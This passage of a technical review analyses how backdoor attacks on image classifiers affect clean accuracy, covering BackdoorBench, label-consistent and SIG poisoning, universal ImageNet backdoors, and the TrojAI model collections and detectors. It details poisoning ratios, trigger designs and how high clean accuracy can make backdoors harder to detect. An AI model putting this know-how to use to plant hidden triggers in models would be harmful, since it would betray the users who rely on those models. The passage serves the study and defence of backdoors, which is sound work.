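Half of the 12 results are within about a tenth of a point of the prediction, and all but one are within 1.2 points. That is very close for a calculation that uses only the clean baseline. Small misses are expected because airplanes may be easier or harder to classify than the average class, and a network that never predicts "airplane" can no longer misclassify a bird as one.

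The label-consistent attack on EfficientNet-B3 is the exception, and it may support the explanation too. The trigger works on only 1.61% of images there. A network that hasn't learned the trigger must have learned airplanes from the airplanes themselves, so it has no reason to lose the class. (EfficientNet-B3 gives erratic results throughout the benchmark, so this is weak support.)

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of waves in SIG from one to five, presumably at the same 10% ratio. On PreAct-ResNet18, the attack success rate rises from 48.31% to 97.18%, while clean accuracy stays between 84.47% and 84.75%. With a single wave, the backdoor fails on about half of the triggered images, yet the network still loses the same nine points of clean accuracy. This would make sense if the network uses the wave to recognise airplanes, but the wave doesn't always outweigh the features of a dog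 or a truck.

Average accuracy can't prove that the misclassified images are airplanes. A confusion matrix, which counts how many images of each class a network assigns to every class, would show whether they are. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench has a tool for drawing one, and Wu and colleagues offer their trained networks for download, so this would be easy to check. For now, the direct evidence of a whole class being lost comes from Turner and colleagues' experiment on a different network.

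### A poor fit or a missing class

Wu and colleagues also noticed an odd result at the 10% poisoning ratio, where fine-tuning on clean images removes some backdoors that it doesn't remove at 5%. With the label-consistent attack on PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning cuts the attack success rate from 99.92% to 11.34% at the higher ratio, but only from 99.50% to 96.34% at the lower one.

To find out why, they tested the backdoored networks on the clean fine-tuning images before fine-tuning. The network poisoned at 5% got 99% of them right, and the one poisoned at 10% got 92%. Their explanation is that a network fits clean images very well up to some poisoning ratio and less well beyond it. Above that ratio, fine-tuning has more to correct, so it changes the weights more and disturbs the backdoor.

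The account is reasonable, but it treats the poor fit as a general effect of heavy poisoning. Other attacks should then cause similar drops at 10%, yet the blended attack lowers clean accuracy by only 0.43 points at that rate. The other nine classes also seem to be unharmed. If the label-consistent network misses every airplane, its 84.59% accuracy means that it classifies 94.0% of the remaining test images correctly, about the same as the clean network. A missing class also explains why the fit deteriorates at 10%, since that is the rate at which no clean airplanes remain in the training set.

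But the 92% figure doesn't quite fit a total loss of the class. A random selection of 2,500 fine-tuning images would include about 250 airplanes. A network that got 99% of the other images right and no airplanes would score about 89%. To reach 92%, it would have to recognise nearly 30% of the airplanes. The selection could include fewer airplanes by chance, but a total loss would fit the 92% figure only if there were about 200, which is very unlikely.

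The network may have memorised some of these photographs. It had trained on slightly altered copies with the trigger added, and it may recognise a few from the background or the outline even without the trigger. That wouldn't help with airplanes in the test set. If the network did memorise some of the photographs, the missing class accounts for most of the fall from 99% to 92%, and memorisation explains why the fall was smaller than ten points.

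Fine-tuning the networks poisoned at 10% raises clean accuracy to 90.83% for the label-consistent attack and 90.80% for SIG. Airplanes make up a tenth of the test set, so both networks must have learned to recognise some of them, from about 250 clean examples. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the other classes by about 0.8 points, as it does for the blended, LF and SSBA networks at this ratio, both networks now recognise roughly 70% of test airplanes.

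The results for anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside the 500 images the network learns fastest, fit the same explanation. Wu and colleagues found that with the label-consistent attack, these images were all clean at the 5% poisoning ratio and all poisoned at 10%. At 10%, every airplane has the trigger, so the trigger alone is enough to label the whole class, and the network presumably learns that shortcut very early.

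A missing class can't fully explain why fine-tuning works better at 10%, though. The same contrast between the two ratios appears with the input-aware attack, which leaves plenty of clean images in every class.

### The backdoor or the setting

The nine points are a cost of the setting. At 5%, the backdoors work almost as well and most of the accuracy loss disappears. These are the results for PreAct-ResNet18, in per cent, with drops in points in brackets:

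| Attack | Clean accuracy, 5% | Attack success rate, 5% | Clean accuracy, 10% | Attack success rate, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 93.29 (0.61) | 99.50 | 84.59 (9.31) | 99.92 |
| SIG | 93.64 (0.26) | 97.09 | 84.48 (9.42) | 98.27 |

Poisoning all of the airplane images instead of half would raise attack success by 0.42 points with one attack and 1.18 with the other, but lower clean accuracy by about nine points with either. An attacker would have no good reason to do this, and it would require control over every airplane image the victim collects.

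The VGG-19 results are more direct evidence that the backdoor can survive without the drop in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the SIG network from the 10% setting raises its clean accuracy from 81.69% to 86.89%, recovering more than half of the loss, and the trigger still works on 98.16% of images.

The drop can exceed one point even when half of the class is clean. At the 5% ratio on VGG-19, SIG lowers clean accuracy by 0.97 points, the same as the blended attack, but the label-consistent attack lowers it by 2.30, compared with 0.97 to 1.55 for the four data-poisoning attacks that change labels. Its trigger also works on only 43.06% of images there, so the attacker does poorly on both measures. The altered airplanes may be bad training examples for that network.

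None of these papers tested poisoning more than half of the class but less than all of it. The fine-tuning results suggest that a few hundred clean airplane images could prevent most of the damage, but those networks trained on the clean images after the poisoned ones, and the fine-tuning data contained no triggers. A network that trained on 250 clean airplane images and 4,750 poisoned ones from the start might do worse.

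### Where the class runs out on other datasets

A clean-label attack poisons every image in its target class when the poisoning ratio equals that class's share of the training set. That share is 1% for CIFAR-100 (500 of 50,000 images) and 0.5% for Tiny ImageNet (500 of 100,000). GTSRB's classes differ in size, and BackdoorBench's target class makes up 0.48% of the test set. If its share of the 39,209 training images is similar, the class has about 190 training images, and a ratio of about 0.5% would poison them all.

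| Dataset | Training images in the target class | Ratio that uses up the class | Approximate drop if the network misses the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 9.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 0.7 points |
| GTSRB | about 190 | about 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 0.5% | 0.3 points |

A poisoning ratio that looks modest on CIFAR-10 can therefore be extreme on other datasets. Of the five ratios in BackdoorBench, only 0.1% and 0.5% leave any of the target class clean in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, only 0.1% does, and the same is probably true of GTSRB.

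On every dataset here except CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack could therefore reduce accuracy on the target class to zero and still meet the one-point standard. For those datasets, a minimum accuracy for every class, like the one Barni and colleagues give for their traffic signs, is much more informative than a small average drop.

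## Figures on ImageNet

On the full ImageNet dataset, the drops measured against a plausible clean baseline are close to zero. But they come from an unusual attack that targets all 1,000 classes at once and poisons well under 1% of the images. For the better-known attacks, the published results either take their baseline from another source or have none. One of these results implies a drop of more than three percentage points, most of which is probably unrelated to the backdoor.

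### Which ImageNet

The full ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images, about 1,280 per class, and networks usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels. The test set has 50 images per class. Many papers use the name "ImageNet" for a smaller dataset, such as Tiny ImageNet or the subset of classes used in the paper that introduced SSBA. A drop measured on a subset can't be treated as the drop on the full dataset, because the network has fewer classes to confuse and fewer images to learn from.

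Poisoning ratios are also hard to compare across datasets of such different sizes. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set changes 50 images in CIFAR-10, or 1% of a class, but about 1,280 in ImageNet, as many as a whole class contains. Poisoning 10% of ImageNet means adding the trigger to about 128,000 images, roughly 100 for every clean image of the target class.

### A three-point drop from a borrowed baseline

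In the supplement to BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues report two attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 with all 1,000 classes. They poisoned 0.1% of the images so that triggered images would not greatly outnumber the clean images of the target class. The network attacked with BadNets scored 69.21% on clean images, with an attack success rate of 75.86%. The network attacked with the blended method scored 69.24%, with an attack success rate of 98.59%.

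They compare these scores with 72.33%, a figure for the same architecture from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Against that figure, the drops are 3.12 and 3.09 points, which they call slight. The supplement gives training settings for the four smaller datasets but not for ImageNet. It also doesn't give the image size or say whether training started from scratch, so readers can't tell how closely the training matched that of the 72.33% model.

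The backdoor is unlikely to have caused a loss this large. A 3.12-point drop is about 1,560 extra errors, and the target class has only 50 test images, so nearly all of them would have to be on images of other classes. The two networks' scores also differ by only 0.03 points, or 15 images, although one trigger is a patch and the other covers the whole picture. On CIFAR-10 at the 10% ratio, the drops for these two attacks differed by more than two points. Such different triggers would be unlikely to cause nearly equal losses, whereas a weaker training recipe would lower both scores by the same amount.

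### A backdoor for every class

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, trained their own clean network for comparison. They wanted one backdoor that could make a classifier assign any image to any of the 1,000 classes. Planting a separate backdoor for each class would require poisoning hundreds of images per class, more than 10% of the dataset in total.

One attack gives each class its own trigger but makes the triggers share parts, so that learning one helps the network learn the others. It runs 25 images of each class through a ready-made classifier and reduces the results to a code of 30 zeros and ones per class, so that similar classes get similar codes. Each class's trigger is its code, drawn either as a black-and-white grid in the top left corner or as coloured rectangles blended over the whole image at α = 0.2. In one experiment, a single image was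 poisoned for each of 100 classes. The attack success rate on those classes rose from almost nothing to over 70% as more images were poisoned for the other 900.

Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch with 2,000, 5,000 or 8,000 poisoned images (0.16%, 0.39% or 0.62% of the dataset). Their grid trigger covers 3.8% of each image, which is consistent with the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. Its attack success rates were 80.1%, 95.5% and 95.7%, respectively. They report that the backdoored networks matched the clean network's accuracy of 68.49% in every run.

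They also ended training when accuracy stopped improving or the network began to overfit. In a simpler attack they tested, which gives each class an unrelated random patch, the network learns the patches only after about 70 epochs, once it has begun to overfit. A victim who stops training earlier may therefore avoid the backdoor without losing clean accuracy. But the network learns the overlapping triggers gradually, so stopping early enough to avoid them would lower clean accuracy considerably.

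Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced the easily visible grids and rectangles with faint noise over the whole 224-by-224 image. They linked classes with similar codes in a graph, which a small network used to produce one noise pattern per class. The network's training rewarded patterns that fooled a ready-made classifier and penalised visible changes. They tried five limits on visibility, with a typical pixel changing by about 12 brightness levels out of 255 at the loosest and about 5 at the strictest.

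The table gives the clean accuracy, in per cent, of Lin and colleagues' backdoored networks. The ResNet-18 figures are means and standard deviations over the five limits, with the drop from a clean baseline of 69.71% in brackets. Lin and colleagues give no clean baseline for the other two networks.

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
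| 0.16% | 2 | 69.72 ± 0.30 (−0.01) | 74.60 | 61.62 |
| 0.39% | 5 | 69.66 ± 0.20 (0.05) | 75.17 | 61.46 |
| 0.62% | 8 | 69.70 ± 0.07 (0.01) | 74.84 | 61.15 |

On ResNet-18, the backdoors have attack success rates of 72.0%, 85.8% and 93.8%. A mean could hide one network with low clean accuracy, but none of five values can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. The lowest clean accuracy that any of these ResNet-18 networks could have is therefore about 69.1%, a drop of about 0.6 points. All 15 networks are thus within one point of the baseline.

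Lin and colleagues don't say whether they trained the clean network themselves or used the ready-made ResNet-18 that was used in designing the triggers. If it was ready-made, the near-perfect agreement is partly luck. Comparing the rows with each other avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. Going from two poisoned images per class to eight changes the mean accuracy by only 0.02 points.

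The two papers on universal backdoors describe almost the same training for ResNet-18. Both train for 90 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold every 30, with the same momentum and weight decay. Yet their clean baselines differ by 1.22 points, which is more than the largest drop consistent with the common claim. Schneider and colleagues used early stopping, which may explain some of the gap.

The BackdoorBench result can also be checked against these baselines. The BadNets and blended networks of Wu and colleagues lose about half a point against the 69.71% baseline and gain about 0.7 against the 68.49% one. Neither baseline is a proper match, because PreAct-ResNet18 arranges its layers a little differently from ResNet-18, but estimates ranging from −0.7 to 3.1 points are too far apart to measure the drop well.

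### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Schneider and colleagues' networks all learned the backdoor and the ordinary task at the same time. An attacker can also poison the data that a user gathers to fine-tune a pretrained network.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, but also list results without it. They fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers on the full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, with the BadNets attack at ratios of 1% and 10%. All three networks have 12 transformer blocks and range in width from ViT-T, the narrowest, to ViT-B. The table gives accuracies and attack success rates in per cent.

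| Network | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, 10% poisoned | Attack success rate | Difference in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 71.21 | 0.19 | 71.08 | 97.89 | 0.13 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.10 | 0.15 | 78.99 | 98.12 | 0.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.90 | 97.02 | 81.55 | 97.27 | 0.35 |

Zhu and colleagues report no clean baseline for these networks. But the attack failed on ViT-T and ViT-S at the 1% ratio, so those two networks went through the same fine-tuning without gaining a working backdoor. If they serve as baselines, the drops at the 10% ratio are 0.13 and 0.11 points. The true drops may be somewhat larger, because a failed attack still leaves about 12,800 mislabeled images in the training set, and these could lower the baseline accuracy on their own.

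For ViT-B, the backdoor works at both poisoning ratios, so the 0.35 points are the accuracy lost by using ten times as much poison. The defended networks provide another comparison. The defence adds a small side branch to the network, steers the backdoor into it during training and then removes the branch. Zhu and colleagues tried four branch sizes on ViT-B, presumably at the 10% ratio, since one of the four results matches their main one. The defended networks scored between 81.77% and 81.84%, and the trigger worked on less than 3% of images. The undefended network scored 81.55%, which is 0.22 to 0.29 points lower. The defence also changes how the rest of the network trains, so these aren't matched baselines, but they too suggest that the backdoor lowers accuracy by well under one point.

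Those losses are small for an attack whose triggered images outnumber the clean images of the target class by about 100 to 1. They could still include a complete loss of accuracy on that class, which would lower ViT-S's average accuracy by only about 0.08 points. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the clean images of the class keep their correct labels.

Pretraining may be part of the reason the drops are small. Zhu and colleagues plotted how two ResNet-18 networks represent clean CIFAR-10 images and images with the BadNets trigger. The triggered images form a fairly isolated cluster in the network pretrained on ImageNet, but are mixed in with the clean images in the randomly initialised one. A network that already separates the two kinds of image may be able to learn the backdoor without changing much else. The plots don't measure the effect on clean accuracy, and none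 of these papers trains the same network from both starting points and reports the drop for each.

Lin and colleagues tested a transformer that can be roughly compared with ViT-T and ViT-S. Its accuracy of about 61% is some ten points below even ViT-T's, which suggests that they trained it from scratch. With two poisoned images per class, their attack succeeds only 5.10% of the time on this network. With eight, it succeeds 75.37% of the time and clean accuracy falls by 0.47 points. That loss is about four times as large as for ViT-T or ViT-S, at a sixteenth of the poisoning ratio. This would be consistent with pretraining protecting clean accuracy, but the attacks also differ in their triggers and number of targets (1,000 versus one). The difference could also be noise, since Lin and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores vary by 0.57 points in no consistent order.

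Results on CIFAR-10 are a reason for caution. The pretrained transformer in BackdoorBench lost 0.09 points of clean accuracy under the blended attack but 1.98 under BadNets. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a white square or a black line as the trigger. Two defences removed most of the backdoor and raised the network's clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Unless the defences improve training in some other way, the backdoor had lowered clean accuracy by about a point.

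### Whether more classes mean a larger drop

The figures don't show a larger drop with 1,000 classes than with ten, although Manoj and Blum's argument about spare capacity suggests they should. On CIFAR-10 at a 0.5% poisoning ratio, the four data-poisoning attacks in BackdoorBench that change labels lowered the clean accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 by 0.05 to 0.49 points. On ImageNet at 0.39% and 0.62%, the attack of Lin and colleagues lowered mean clean accuracy by 0.05 and 0.01 points, and it worked more reliably than most of the CIFAR-10 attacks. But the two sets of results differ in almost every other way, including the trigger, the image size and the number of targets. Even the similar ratios are misleading, because 0.5% of CIFAR-10 is 250 images and 0.62% of ImageNet is about 8,000.

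Schneider and colleagues came closer to a suitable experiment by building three larger datasets from the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes in ImageNet-21K. They trained a ResNet-101 on each, with 12,000 poisoned images. The attack success rate fell from 99.73% with 2,000 classes to 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. The poisoning ratio also fell, from 0.40% to 0.15%, because the datasets grew while the number of poisoned images stayed at 12,000. However, they compared clean accuracy only on the 1,000-class dataset, so these networks can't be used to tell whether the drop grows with the number of classes.

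Even a well-designed comparison would need repeated runs. A score of 69.7% on ImageNet's 50,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images, only slightly less than the 0.24 points for a score of 93.65% on CIFAR-10's 10,000. Scores also vary between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.25 points, which is within the range Lin and colleagues found across their triggers, it would take about six clean and six backdoored networks for a 0.3-point drop to reach twice its standard error. None of the four papers repeats its ImageNet training nearly that many times with the trigger held fixed.

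Adding classes usually makes the task harder, so separating the effect of the number of classes from that of difficulty would take further work. One could compare 100 easily distinguished classes with 100 dog breeds, then add classes to each set while keeping the images per class and the poisoning ratio fixed.

None of these papers gives a full-ImageNet result with a matched clean baseline for the usual single-target form of BadNets, blended, WaNet or the input-aware attack. For BadNets, Wu and colleagues use a borrowed baseline, and Zhu and colleagues have only stand-ins for a baseline. For the blended attack, there is only the borrowed baseline. The patch and blended triggers of Schneider and colleagues come closest to a matched test of these two attacks, but they target all 1,000 classes.

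These papers report no full-ImageNet figures of any kind for WaNet or the input-aware attack, though some may exist elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues tested both attacks, but only on smaller datasets. Wu and colleagues say researchers rarely evaluate backdoors on ImageNet because doing so takes so much computing and memory. The input-aware attack presumably needs even more, because it trains a trigger generator alongside the classifier.

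## TrojAI and other collections of backdoored models

Most of the drops reported so far compare one backdoored network with one clean network. TrojAI, a US government research program, trained hundreds of each. In all published averages for its traffic-sign networks, the drop is below 0.15 percentage points. But the program released only networks with accuracy above 99%, so the drop for any released network must be less than one point, even against a perfect baseline.

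### How TrojAI built its networks

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019. It wanted to know whether someone who receives a finished network can tell if it contains a backdoor, which the program calls a "trojan". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained networks, roughly half of them backdoored, in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released some of these for research teams to develop detectors and kept others on its own server to test the detectors.

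The first TrojAI rounds were on image classification. NIST invented about 600 traffic signs, chose a few as the classes for each network, and pasted them onto photographs of roads, varying the angle, size and weather. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the description of round 1, lists 1,000 networks with five classes each. The trigger is a single-colour polygon with 3 to 12 sides, placed on the sign like the Post-it note in BadNets. It covers roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, and triggered images make up roughly 10% or 50% of the target class. If the five classes are equal in size, about 2% or 10% of the whole training set is poisoned.

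Round 2 was more varied. Its 1,104 networks have between 5 and 25 classes and use more than 20 architectures, according to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*. Some have polygon triggers, and others are triggered by an Instagram-style filter that changes the colours of the whole picture. The trigger may work on signs of one class, two classes or every class.

NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes round 3, which has 1,008 networks and keeps the design of round 2 but adds adversarial training. Adversarial training alters some training images to mislead the network, so that it learns to resist such changes. NIST limited the alterations to 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel and applied them to 10% or 30% of the training batches. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020), which announced the round, mentions concerns about false positives in round 2. Small changes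 to an image can often fool a clean network too, and a detector may mistake this weakness for a backdoor.

TrojAI (2020) told participants in *Round4 Is Now Live* that a network in round 4 could have several triggers. A trigger could also be conditional; for example, a polygon might work only in one part of the sign or only if it is red.

### The averages for rounds 0 and 1

*Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a backdoor detector, gives the average accuracy of the networks in round 1 and in round 0, a trial run with 200 networks. Half the networks in each round are backdoored. The table gives accuracies and attack success rates in per cent and drops in percentage points.

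| Round and architecture | Networks | Clean baseline | Backdoored | Drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, DenseNet-121 | 63 | 99.90 | 99.76 | 0.14 | 99.82 |
| 0, Inception-v3 | 69 | 99.75 | 99.69 | 0.06 | 99.87 |
| 0, ResNet50 | 68 | 99.76 | 99.68 | 0.08 | 99.80 |
| 1, DenseNet-121 | 313 | 99.88 | 99.81 | 0.07 | 99.88 |
| 1, Inception-v3 | 250 | 99.89 | 99.85 | 0.04 | 99.84 |
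| 1, ResNet50 | 437 | 99.83 | 99.81 | 0.02 | 99.58 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' accuracy as on a par with that of the clean ones. That is right in percentage points, since the drop, weighted by the number of networks, averages about 0.09 points in round 0 and 0.04 in round 1. But the backdoored networks are less accurate in all six comparisons, which would happen only once in 64 times if backdoors made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss. For DenseNet-121 in round 0, the error rate more than doubles, from 0.10% to 0.24%.

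These averages are much less sensitive to chance variation between training runs than a comparison of two networks. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies from network to network. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, then with half of each architecture's networks backdoored, the standard error of a round 1 drop would be about 0.02 points. The ResNet50 drop would be no larger than its standard error, and the DenseNet-121 drop would be about three times its standard error.

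The comparison is valid only between groups, because no backdoored network has a matching clean network. Each network learns its own selection of signs, and some selections are harder than others. Averaging over hundreds of networks should cancel out these differences in difficulty, as long as NIST assigned the signs without regard to whether a network would get a backdoor.

Round 1 is better evidence than Round 0. NIST's *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* warns that researchers should not use that dataset, because it was made to test the program's infrastructure. The networks that Zhang and colleagues averaged may not be the same ones, but they come from the same trial run. In Round 1, a software bug left four of the training networks labelled "poisoned" without any trigger, but four networks out of about 500 are too few to change the averages noticeably.

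For rounds 2 and 3, NIST describes accuracy only as above 99%, but it supplies a file of final training statistics with each network, which readers could use to calculate the same averages. Those statistics would be better for this than the sample images supplied with the networks. Round 2 has only 10 or 20 sample images per class, so a five-class network may have as few as 50, and a single error would lower its accuracy by two points.

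### What the accuracy requirement hides

NIST calls the networks in rounds 1 to 3 "human level", with a classification accuracy above 99%. Reese and colleagues mention "release criteria for accuracy" but don't give a number. The minimum for release in those rounds was presumably 99%.

Requiring high accuracy from every network made the detection test fairer, because a detector can't easily distinguish a backdoor from bad training when a network keeps misclassifying one kind of sign. False positives were a major problem throughout the program, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassification.

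Requiring every released network to score above 99% seriously limits the collection's use for measuring drops. No network can score above 100%, so the drop must be less than one point, or less than 0.88 points against the 99.88% baseline for DenseNet-121 in round 1. An attack that reliably lowered accuracy by two points would produce no releasable networks, and the collection would contain no evidence that anyone had tried it.

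The requirement can also make a drop of less than one point look smaller. Suppose clean networks average 99.8%, and an attack's backdoored networks average 99.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. About half of the backdoored networks would fail the requirement. The other half would average about 99.3%, so the collection would show a drop of 0.5 points instead of the attack's actual average of 0.8. Clean networks must meet the requirement too, but hardly any would fail, so their average would stay the same.

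The round 1 averages suggest that the effect there was milder than this. The released backdoored networks had an average error of at most 0.19%, depending on the architecture, so fewer than a quarter of them can have scored below 99.2%. Most were probably well above the 99% limit. If many backdoored networks had ended up just below it, we would expect many others just above it. This argument doesn't cover training runs that failed outright, as the input-aware attack on VGG-19 apparently did in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues published that result, but TrojAI's criteria would have excluded the network.

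The number of networks rejected for missing the accuracy criteria would show how much those criteria matter, but the published counts give only an upper limit. Reese and colleagues list "leftover" networks for some rounds, which either missed the criteria or were not needed.

| Round | Released or used for testing | Leftover | Rejection rate if every leftover network had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
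| 3 | 1,584 | 867 | 35% |
| 4 | 1,583 | 1,835 | 54% |

If the program kept all its failed networks, the true rejection rates could be anywhere from zero to these figures. The counts also combine clean and backdoored networks, but the selection effect depends on how much more often the backdoored ones fail. Reese and colleagues list no leftover networks for rounds 1 and 2. Anyone with access to the leftover networks from other rounds could determine the size of this effect by measuring their clean accuracy and adding them back into the averages.

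The proportion of backdoored networks, which is half, doesn't indicate the failure rate either, because NIST wanted an even split and could train networks until it had enough of each kind. Some selection also took place before training, since the program put at most four triggers in one network. Reese and colleagues describe this limit as a practical compromise between the number of triggers and the risk of misclassification. Attacks with many more triggers might have lowered clean accuracy further.

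The TrojAI networks are good evidence that there are many backdoors with almost no clean-accuracy drop, across several architectures, but they can't be used to estimate how often an attacker's first attempt would produce one.

### A collection without a stated minimum

Zhang and colleagues also trained 900 networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, using code from TrojAI. They mention no minimum accuracy for these networks. A third of the networks are clean, a third have an all-to-one backdoor, and a third have an "any-to-any" backdoor, which counts as successful if a digit with the trigger gets any wrong label. They used two triggers, called type I and type II, and poisoned 10%, 15% or 20% of the training images.

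The architectures are all small. BadNet has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, like the digit network of Gu and colleagues. ModdedBadNet has only one fully connected layer, and ModdedLeNet5 has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' average clean accuracies (%), with drops in percentage points in brackets.

| Network | Clean baseline | Any-to-any, type I | Any-to-any, type II | All-to-one, type I | All-to-one, type II |
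|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.1 | 98.9 (0.2) | 99.0 (0.1) | 98.8 (0.3) | 98.9 (0.2) |
| ModdedBadNet | 98.8 | 97.2 (1.6) | 96.5 (2.3) | 97.6 (1.2) | 97.4 (1.4) |
| ModdedLeNet5 | 98.7 | 98.0 (0.7) | 97.3 (1.4) | 98.0 (0.7) | 97.5 (1.2) |

Six of the 12 average drops exceed one percentage point, on a dataset so easy that a small network classifies about 99% of the digits correctly. Each average probably covers about 50 networks, so one unlucky training run is unlikely to explain drops this large. The attacks worked on at least 97.3% of triggered images in every case.

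These results illustrate how requiring a minimum accuracy can remove the larger drops from a collection. If Zhang and colleagues had required 98%, all three clean baselines would have passed, along with six of the backdoored averages, which had drops of 0.1 to 0.7 points. The other six, all with drops above one point, would have failed. (A real minimum would apply to individual networks, so some from each group might pass or fail, but the effect would be similar.) A reader of the filtered collection would conclude that backdoors on MNIST always reduce clean accuracy by less than a point.

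BadNet's drops are close to those from Gu and colleagues' single-pixel attacks on a similar network. ModdedBadNet loses several times as much accuracy with the same triggers, although its clean baseline is only 0.3 points lower. It has one fewer layer, which may leave less spare capacity for the backdoor, consistent with Manoj and Blum's argument. But ModdedLeNet5 has one more layer than BadNet and still loses more accuracy, so the number of layers can't fully explain the difference. The training may have suited BadNet better.

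The averages combine all three poisoning ratios, so they don't show whether the drop grows from 10% to 20%. The training set has 60,000 images at every ratio, so the triggered images seem to replace clean ones (12,000 at the highest ratio). Part of the drop could come from having fewer clean images.

### Clean accuracy as a clue for detectors

Clean accuracy would be a very weak signal for detecting backdoors in TrojAI's round 1, even though the backdoored networks were slightly less accurate on average. With an average drop of 0.04 points and the same assumed standard deviation of 0.2, a randomly chosen clean network would be more accurate than a randomly chosen backdoored one only about 56% of the time. For DenseNet-121, the figure would be about 60%. Someone using this signal would also need comparable clean networks to know what accuracy to expect.

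Cassandra, the detector built by Zhang and colleagues, looks for one small pattern that makes a network misclassify most images when added to them. It doesn't use clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues expected backdoored networks to need a weaker pattern, because the backdoor brings the boundaries between classes closer together. They trained a second network to recognise the patterns that come from backdoored networks, and it classified 92.0% of the round 1 networks correctly, compared with 74.0% for Neural Cleanse. The backdoors therefore change these networks detectably, even though clean accuracy barely changes.

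Reese and colleagues also examined whether detectors do better on more accurate or less accurate networks. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree that uses a network's properties to predict whether the detector will be right. In round 4, with 14 detectors from two teams, backdoored networks with lower accuracy on poisoned test images were harder to detect. In round 11, a later image-classification round with 96 detectors from six teams, higher accuracy on both clean and poisoned images made detection harder, shifting detection accuracy by about four points on average.

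The two results are opposite, at least for accuracy on poisoned images. Reese and colleagues suggest that the detectors and datasets had changed in the 18 months between the rounds, and they give more weight to round 11 because its dataset was better balanced. If the round 11 result holds, keeping clean accuracy high may also make a backdoor slightly harder to detect. However, the analysis finds only a correlation, and networks with high clean accuracy may differ from the others in their number of classes or their training.

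TrojAI later added rounds in which teams tried to remove backdoors, and clean accuracy counted directly towards their scores. The main measure, called fidelity, is

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before)

If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 99.8% to 98.8%, its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. At that level, losing one point of clean accuracy lowers fidelity about as much as leaving the trigger working on another 1% of images. Unlike the defence score in BackdoorBench, fidelity also rises when clean accuracy improves. The fine-tuned WaNet and input-aware networks in BackdoorBench are counterexamples to Reese and colleagues' claim that removing a backdoor always lowers clean accuracy.

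## Why reports of the same attack disagree

Papers report clean accuracies from 89.71% to 94.32% for networks backdoored with WaNet when 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned. This 4.6-point range is about nine times the clean-accuracy drop that Do and colleagues measured with Nguyen and Tran's own code. Chance explains a little of the range, but most of it comes from differences in the network, the training recipe and how each paper sets up the attack.

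### The same attack in several papers

Papers on defences are a good source of repeat measurements because their authors usually train the attacked networks themselves. The table gives clean accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with no defence and a poisoning ratio of 10%. Dashes mark missing values.

| Source and network | Clean baseline | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran, PreAct-ResNet18 | – | – | – | 94.15 | 94.65 |
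| Do and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | 94.82 | – | – | 94.32 | 94.58 |
| BackdoorBench (2022), PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90 | 91.32 | 93.47 | 91.25 | 90.67 |
| Zhu and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | – | 93.49 | 94.39 | 92.44 | 92.98 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | – | 94.36 | 94.57 | 94.21 | 94.66 |
| Zhu and colleagues, WRN-16-1 | 91.19 | 90.46 | 90.30 | 89.71 | – |

Zhu and colleagues trained all their attacked networks with the same recipe, so the differences between their three rows come mainly from the network. Moving from WRN-16-1, a narrow 16-layer design, to ResNet-18 adds 3.9 to 4.5 points. Even the closely related ResNet-18 and PreAct-ResNet18 differ by 1.77 points under WaNet and 1.68 under the input-aware attack.

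Subtracting each paper's own baseline reduces the disagreement for WaNet but increases it for BadNets. The three WaNet networks with a baseline span 4.61 points in clean accuracy, but their drops (0.50, 1.48 and 2.65 points) span only 2.15. For BadNets, the BackdoorBench network and the WRN-16-1 have clean accuracies within a point of each other, but their drops are 2.58 and 0.73 points.

The attacks' ranking varies less between reports than their scores do. Networks backdoored with WaNet are 0.26 to 0.54 points less accurate than those backdoored with the input-aware attack in the original papers, in the re-run by Do and colleagues, and on both of the larger networks tested by Zhu and colleagues. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but four in the same direction are less likely to be. BackdoorBench has the opposite order, but its networks probably stopped training too early.

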